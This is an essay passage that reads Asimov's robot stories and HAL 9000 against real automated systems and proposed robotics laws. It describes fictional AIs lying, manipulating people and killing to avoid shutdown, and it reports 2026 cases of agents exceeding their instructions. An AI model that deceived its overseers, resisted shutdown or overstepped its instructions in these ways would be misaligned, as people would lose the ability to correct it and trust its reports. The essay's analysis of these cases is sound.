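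### "Runaround"

Two engineers, Powell and Donovan, need selenium to repair the equipment that shields their station from the sun. Donovan casually tells their only modern robot, Speedy, to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away. Five hours later Speedy hasn't come back because it is running in circles around the pool. It recites Gilbert and Sullivan when the men find it.

Volcanic gas near the pool can corrode a robot's iron body. Speedy is as expensive as a battleship, so its makers strengthened the Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. In the story, robots weigh the laws against each other, and a weak order can balance a strong aversion to danger.

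Suppose, using invented numbers, that the order pulls Speedy toward the pool with a strength of 4. The danger pushes it away with a strength of 10 at the pool, and 2 less for each mile of distance, so three miles out the push is also 4. The push is stronger than the pull if Speedy moves closer and weaker if it moves further away, so it stays on a circle three miles from the pool.

The men try to drive Speedy home by throwing jars of a chemical that gives off more of the gas. If that adds 2 to the push, the robot retreats to four miles and returns to three when the gas drifts away. An order with a strength of 11 would have taken it to the pool. At the end of the story, the men send it to a different pool with orders to get the selenium at all costs, and it returns in 42 minutes.

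As written, the Third Law should never delay an order, because it ranks below the law that robots must obey. A delay becomes possible when the strict ranking is turned into weights, which real engineers also do. Waymo raised a similar possibility in its recall filing, where it said that its cars may have entered closed lanes because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

Powell breaks the deadlock by walking into the deadly sunlight, because the First Law outweighs the other two. An older robot sets off to rescue him first, and it keeps coming after he orders it to stop because he is in danger. But it is too slow to get him back to the shade in time, and only Speedy can. The exception to the Second Law works well only if the robot knows how to prevent the harm as well as how to recognise it.

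### "Little Lost Robot"

In another story in Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), an order has too much force. Physicists at a research base in space sometimes work in weak gamma radiation, which is harmless to humans for half an hour but destroys robots' brains. The robots keep rushing in to drag them out, even when strictly ordered to stay away, because human safety outranks obedience. The government therefore has a dozen robots made with only half of the First Law, so that they may not injure a human but don't have to rescue one.

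The engineers of Auto GCAS, the software that steers fighter jets away from the ground, faced the same problem of a protector that interferes too much. They kept the protection but delayed it until the last 1.5 seconds. The base's solution is riskier, as the robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out. One of the altered robots could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing that it could catch the weight in time. Once the weight was falling, the part of the law the robot still had would not make it catch the weight.

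Then an exhausted physicist tells one of these robots, "Go lose yourself", along with a string of insults. It hides among 62 ordinary robots that look exactly like it, and lies when Calvin orders all of them to tell the truth. The robot has misread the physicist, who only wanted it to go away, and it disobeys Calvin to obey him. One of her colleagues explains that she can't cancel the order because the physicist gave it with the greatest possible urgency and had the most authority over that robot.

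To catch the hidden robot, Calvin's team warns the robots that gamma rays may lie between them and a man in danger, which would make a rescue pointless. The team then uses harmless infrared rays instead. Only the hidden robot has learned at the base to tell the two apart, so it alone gets up to help.

Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us "No"* considers misunderstood commands a more realistic threat than rebellious machines, and ordinary software does follow instructions literally. A route planner set to avoid motorways may send a driver through dozens of villages, but she can see the route on the screen and change the setting. The robot in the story is dangerous because it also predicts what its searchers will try next, which a route planner cannot do.

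### "The Evitable Conflict"

The last story in *I, Robot* is the most relevant to the everyday argument, because its robots have no bodies and only give advice. By 2052, four giant computers called the Machines, one for each region of the Earth, calculate what every industry should produce. Human managers carry out their recommendations, and war and unemployment have disappeared.

A steel company produces 20,000 tons too much, a canal in Mexico falls two months behind, and a mercury mine in Spain misses its targets. Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, notices that the people involved in these small problems belong to a society that opposes the Machines. He concludes that they are ignoring the Machines' advice on purpose, and observes that the Machines can't force anyone to obey. This is step 3 of the everyday argument, that a person is free to reject the output.

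Calvin replies that disobedience doesn't help, because the Machine uses each departure from its advice as data for the next calculation. Suppose a manager always makes 10% more steel than the Machine recommends, and the Machine's target is 100,000 tons. It recommends 90,909 tons, and the manager produces 100,000 while believing he has acted independently.

He is free to reject the advice and does so every time, but output still meets the Machine's target because he is predictable. If he added a random amount between 0 and 20%, the same recommendation would produce between 90,909 and 109,091 tons, and the Machine could control only the average. If he learned of the correction, he could defeat it by following the advice exactly, and output would fall 9% short of the target.

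Calvin also believes that the Machines are deliberately ruining their opponents. The engineer in charge of the canal loses his position after a cave-in, although he swears that he followed the Machine's figures and that it later gave different ones. Calvin thinks the Machines have extended the First Law from individual humans to humanity, and that they now harm a few people slightly to protect themselves, because humanity would suffer without them. When Byerley's staff ask a Machine about the steel, it answers only that the matter "admits of no explanation". Calvin admits that she is guessing, and nobody can check, because each Machine is the product of ten generations of computers that designed their successors.

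The story shows that an adviser can rule in principle, but its Machines rely on features that a credit score or an ordinary route planner lacks. They predict how each person will respond to their advice. They pursue a goal for the whole economy and may give misleading answers to serve it. They also see the results of every decision and advise on nearly all of them, so a manager who avoids one recommendation still faces others.

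A credit-scoring formula doesn't lower applicants' scores further to compensate for a loan officer who habitually approves people with low scores, and a route planner doesn't suggest a left turn because it expects a particular driver to go right. Recommendation feeds that learn from months of clicks come closer to adjusting for people in this way, since they predict individual responses and some aim at long-term engagement, but they don't run an economy.

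The Machines also have power simply because officials follow their advice, so they don't need to outwit anyone. The official in charge of Africa and South America calls his Machine a mere convenience, but he also says, "We take its results. We do what it says." His counterpart in Shanghai says that his own job is largely a sinecure. Even a system that can't steer people, such as a credit score, can decide the outcome if they always follow it. In the SCHUFA case, German lenders refused almost everyone with a low score.

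### HAL 9000

HAL, the computer that runs a spacecraft in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), is probably the most famous disobedient machine in fiction. As Wired (1997) retells the story, HAL reports a fault in a part that keeps the ship in contact with Earth. The astronauts Dave Bowman and Frank Poole find nothing wrong with the part, decide that HAL is malfunctioning and plan to shut it off. HAL kills Poole during a space walk. When Bowman goes out to rescue him, HAL traps Bowman outside and kills the three crew members who are hibernating.

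Bowman then orders HAL to open the doors, and HAL refuses. Northern Public Radio's *When Robots Attack, Who's Responsible?* quotes HAL telling Bowman that the mission is too important to let him jeopardise it, and that HAL knows about the plan to disconnect it. The 1984 sequel, *2010*, traces HAL's refusal to contradictory orders from officials in Washington, including an order to lie, which HAL didn't know how to do.

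HAL and Speedy both have conflicting instructions, but Speedy gets stuck between them, while HAL acts decisively on one. HAL puts the mission set by its operator above the orders of its users, much as the lending software follows the bank and stops the loan officer, although nobody in Washington had told HAL to kill the crew. HAL is sure that the mission matters more than anything the crew might say, so it sees nothing to gain by letting them switch it off. The robot in the off-switch game makes the same calculation when it is certain that its plan is good.

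A narrow system can't go wrong in quite this way. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) compares HAL with Deep Blue, the chess computer. He argues that cheating is unthinkable for Deep Blue, and that a program restricted to playing chess can't commit any other wrong. His argument is about blame and doesn't show that narrow systems are harmless. MCAS was also incapable of wrongdoing, but it contributed to the deaths of 346 people.

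### Judging real machines by the Second Law

None of the narrow systems discussed so far understands the Second Law, but anyone can still use it to judge what they do. This means asking whether the machine acted against a human's order and, if so, whether it did so to prevent harm.

| Case | Against an order? | To prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver ignores a route planner, which calculates a new route | No | Doesn't arise |
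| Auto GCAS pulls up while the pilot is still diving at a target | Yes | Yes |
| MCAS pushes the nose down after the pilots have raised it | Yes | That was its purpose, but it created the danger |
| A Waymo drives into a lane that road workers have closed | Yes | Possibly, if its software was avoiding another hazard |
| Lending software stops a loan officer from approving a customer | Against the officer's, but not the bank's | Unclear, because refusing may harm the customer |

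The law works well for Auto GCAS, where one person gives the orders and the harm is obvious. It is less useful for MCAS. Boeing designed MCAS to make the aircraft safer, so if good intentions were enough, the exception would seem to cover it.

The law doesn't settle the lending case because it doesn't specify whose orders count. Clarke points out that even a robot's owner has no special standing under the law, so a second person could cancel the first person's order. Asimov didn't keep to this in "Little Lost Robot", where the physicist's order is so hard to cancel partly because he had the most authority over the robot.

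The First Law is also weaker than it looks, because a robot can act only on what it knows. Clarke recounts a story in which one robot adds a chemical to a glass of milk and another serves it. Each follows an order that sounds harmless, and together they poison someone. Businesses often divide work between narrow systems similarly. One program may calculate a score and another may send refusals, but neither has any information about how a refusal affects the customer.

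### Murphy and Woods's alternative laws

The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods argued in *Beyond Asimov* (2009) that engineers should stop using the Three Laws as a framework for real robots. Militaries were already arming robots, which made the First Law outdated. Robots couldn't reliably recognise people or understand spoken orders. Many expensive robots couldn't protect themselves, although a cheap robot vacuum cleaner could detect stairs.

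Some of this is out of date. Language models now handle ordinary spoken requests well, though recognising who is entitled to give an order remains difficult, as Waymo's trouble with road closures and police suggests. Murphy and Woods's main objection, which doesn't depend on technology, is that the Three Laws make the robot responsible for safety, whereas in law a robot is a product. After an accident, people look for whoever built the robot badly, set it up wrongly or failed to stop it.

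In simplified form, their alternative laws are:

1. People may not deploy a robot unless they and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics.
2. A robot must respond to people in ways that suit their roles.
3. A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it transfers control smoothly to others and keeps to the first two laws.

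The law about deployment calls for practical measures, such as a recorder that shows what the robot was doing before an accident and a plan for lost radio contact. Murphy and Woods criticise researchers' habit of asking for forgiveness instead of permission. In 1995, for example, a university team set out to cross the United States in a self-steering car without all the required permits, and the authorities stopped them in Kansas.

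The law about roles replaces Asimov's law of obedience. Under it, a robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the request. This resembles the checks that Briggs and Scheutz gave their robot to decide when to refuse. The role law would also handle the lending case better than Asimov's, if the bank had specified what its loan officers may decide.

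The requirement for a smooth transfer of control is the most useful of the three for judging the systems in earlier sections. Auto GCAS returns the jet to the pilot in a climb. The transfer was much rougher for pilots who disconnected MCAS, because they got back a badly trimmed aircraft. Murphy and Woods accept that a pilot may be unable to override some automatic protections when there is too little time to react, but they require designers to identify those situations in advance and plan how control will change hands.

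"Highest standards" and "appropriate" responses are vague, and companies will disagree about what they require. But a company, unlike a robot vacuum cleaner, can explain its conduct, and a regulator can ask for its safety plan.

### Laws for developers to obey

Governments have occasionally taken the Three Laws literally. In 2007, South Korea planned a robot ethics charter that would reflect them, and in 2016 a draft report in the European Parliament proposed them as guiding principles. Critics objected that rules written for fictional robots could not protect real people, and both ideas faded. Hedlund and Persson tell this history in *Who Should Obey Asimov’s Laws of Robotics?* (2024) and ask whether the laws would work better if humans had to obey them.

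In their version, every law begins with the duty of AI developers to ensure that an algorithm doesn't injure people, obeys orders and protects itself. The Zeroth Law, which Asimov added in 1985, ranks above these and forbids harm to humanity as a whole.

Hedlund and Persson test the idea on the recommendation algorithms in search engines and social media. The Second Law doesn't specify whether the algorithm should obey its developer or its user, and some users are hackers, so they limit obedience to "authorised humans". They also change the Third Law so that the algorithm must preserve itself as its developer intended it to be, since it might otherwise become harmful as it learns.

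The bank's software identifies the loan officer correctly, and the dispute is about what she should be allowed to decide. Her case doesn't fit the claim that telling authorised from unauthorised users is primarily a technical problem, although the claim is true of passwords.

Hedlund and Persson also conclude that the Zeroth Law requires developers to stop personalised results from damaging democracy, perhaps by showing everyone who makes the same search the same results. They assume that damaging democracy harms humanity, and they hold that personalised results damage it by giving people very different views of the world. The experiments on real feeds found small effects on political attitudes or none, so a developer could reasonably reply that she has broken no law. Making developers responsible instead of robots settles who must answer for harm, but people still have to agree on what counts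 as harm and what causes it.

Hedlund and Persson also apply their laws to three imagined superintelligent systems. The laws still hold in principle for a system that understands nothing, although the developer's task becomes enormous. They become less reliable if a system can act as though it understands, because it might persuade its developer that it had followed an order when it hadn't. If a system became conscious in ways its developer couldn't foresee, the laws would not be enough.

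Others have tried adding laws, such as Dariusz Jemielniak's 2025 proposal in IEEE Spectrum that a robot or AI must not deceive people by impersonating a human. The household robots described earlier raise the reverse problem, since a human operator can pass for a robot.

### General-purpose agents

Reports of disobedient AI often concern systems much broader than a credit-scoring system. In 2026, developers reported cases of general-purpose agents exceeding their instructions, including some that OpenAI disclosed in October, according to ABC News.

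A system can exceed its instructions in this way only if it has room to interpret them and a choice of actions. A general-purpose agent has both, because it receives a goal in ordinary language, fills in what the user left out, and chooses among tools that can affect many other systems. A credit-scoring formula receives a fixed set of figures and returns a number. The number can be wrong or unfair, and a bank can misuse it, but the formula cannot take an extra step that nobody asked for.

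Narrow systems that take actions can still override people, but within a much smaller range. MCAS could only move the stabiliser, and an engineer who read its specification could have found the rule that restarted it after five seconds. A driverless car is harder to inspect because much of its behaviour is learned, but it can only drive. A coding agent is usually a general-purpose model sold for one job, so the reports from 2026 are relevant to it but not to a route planner.
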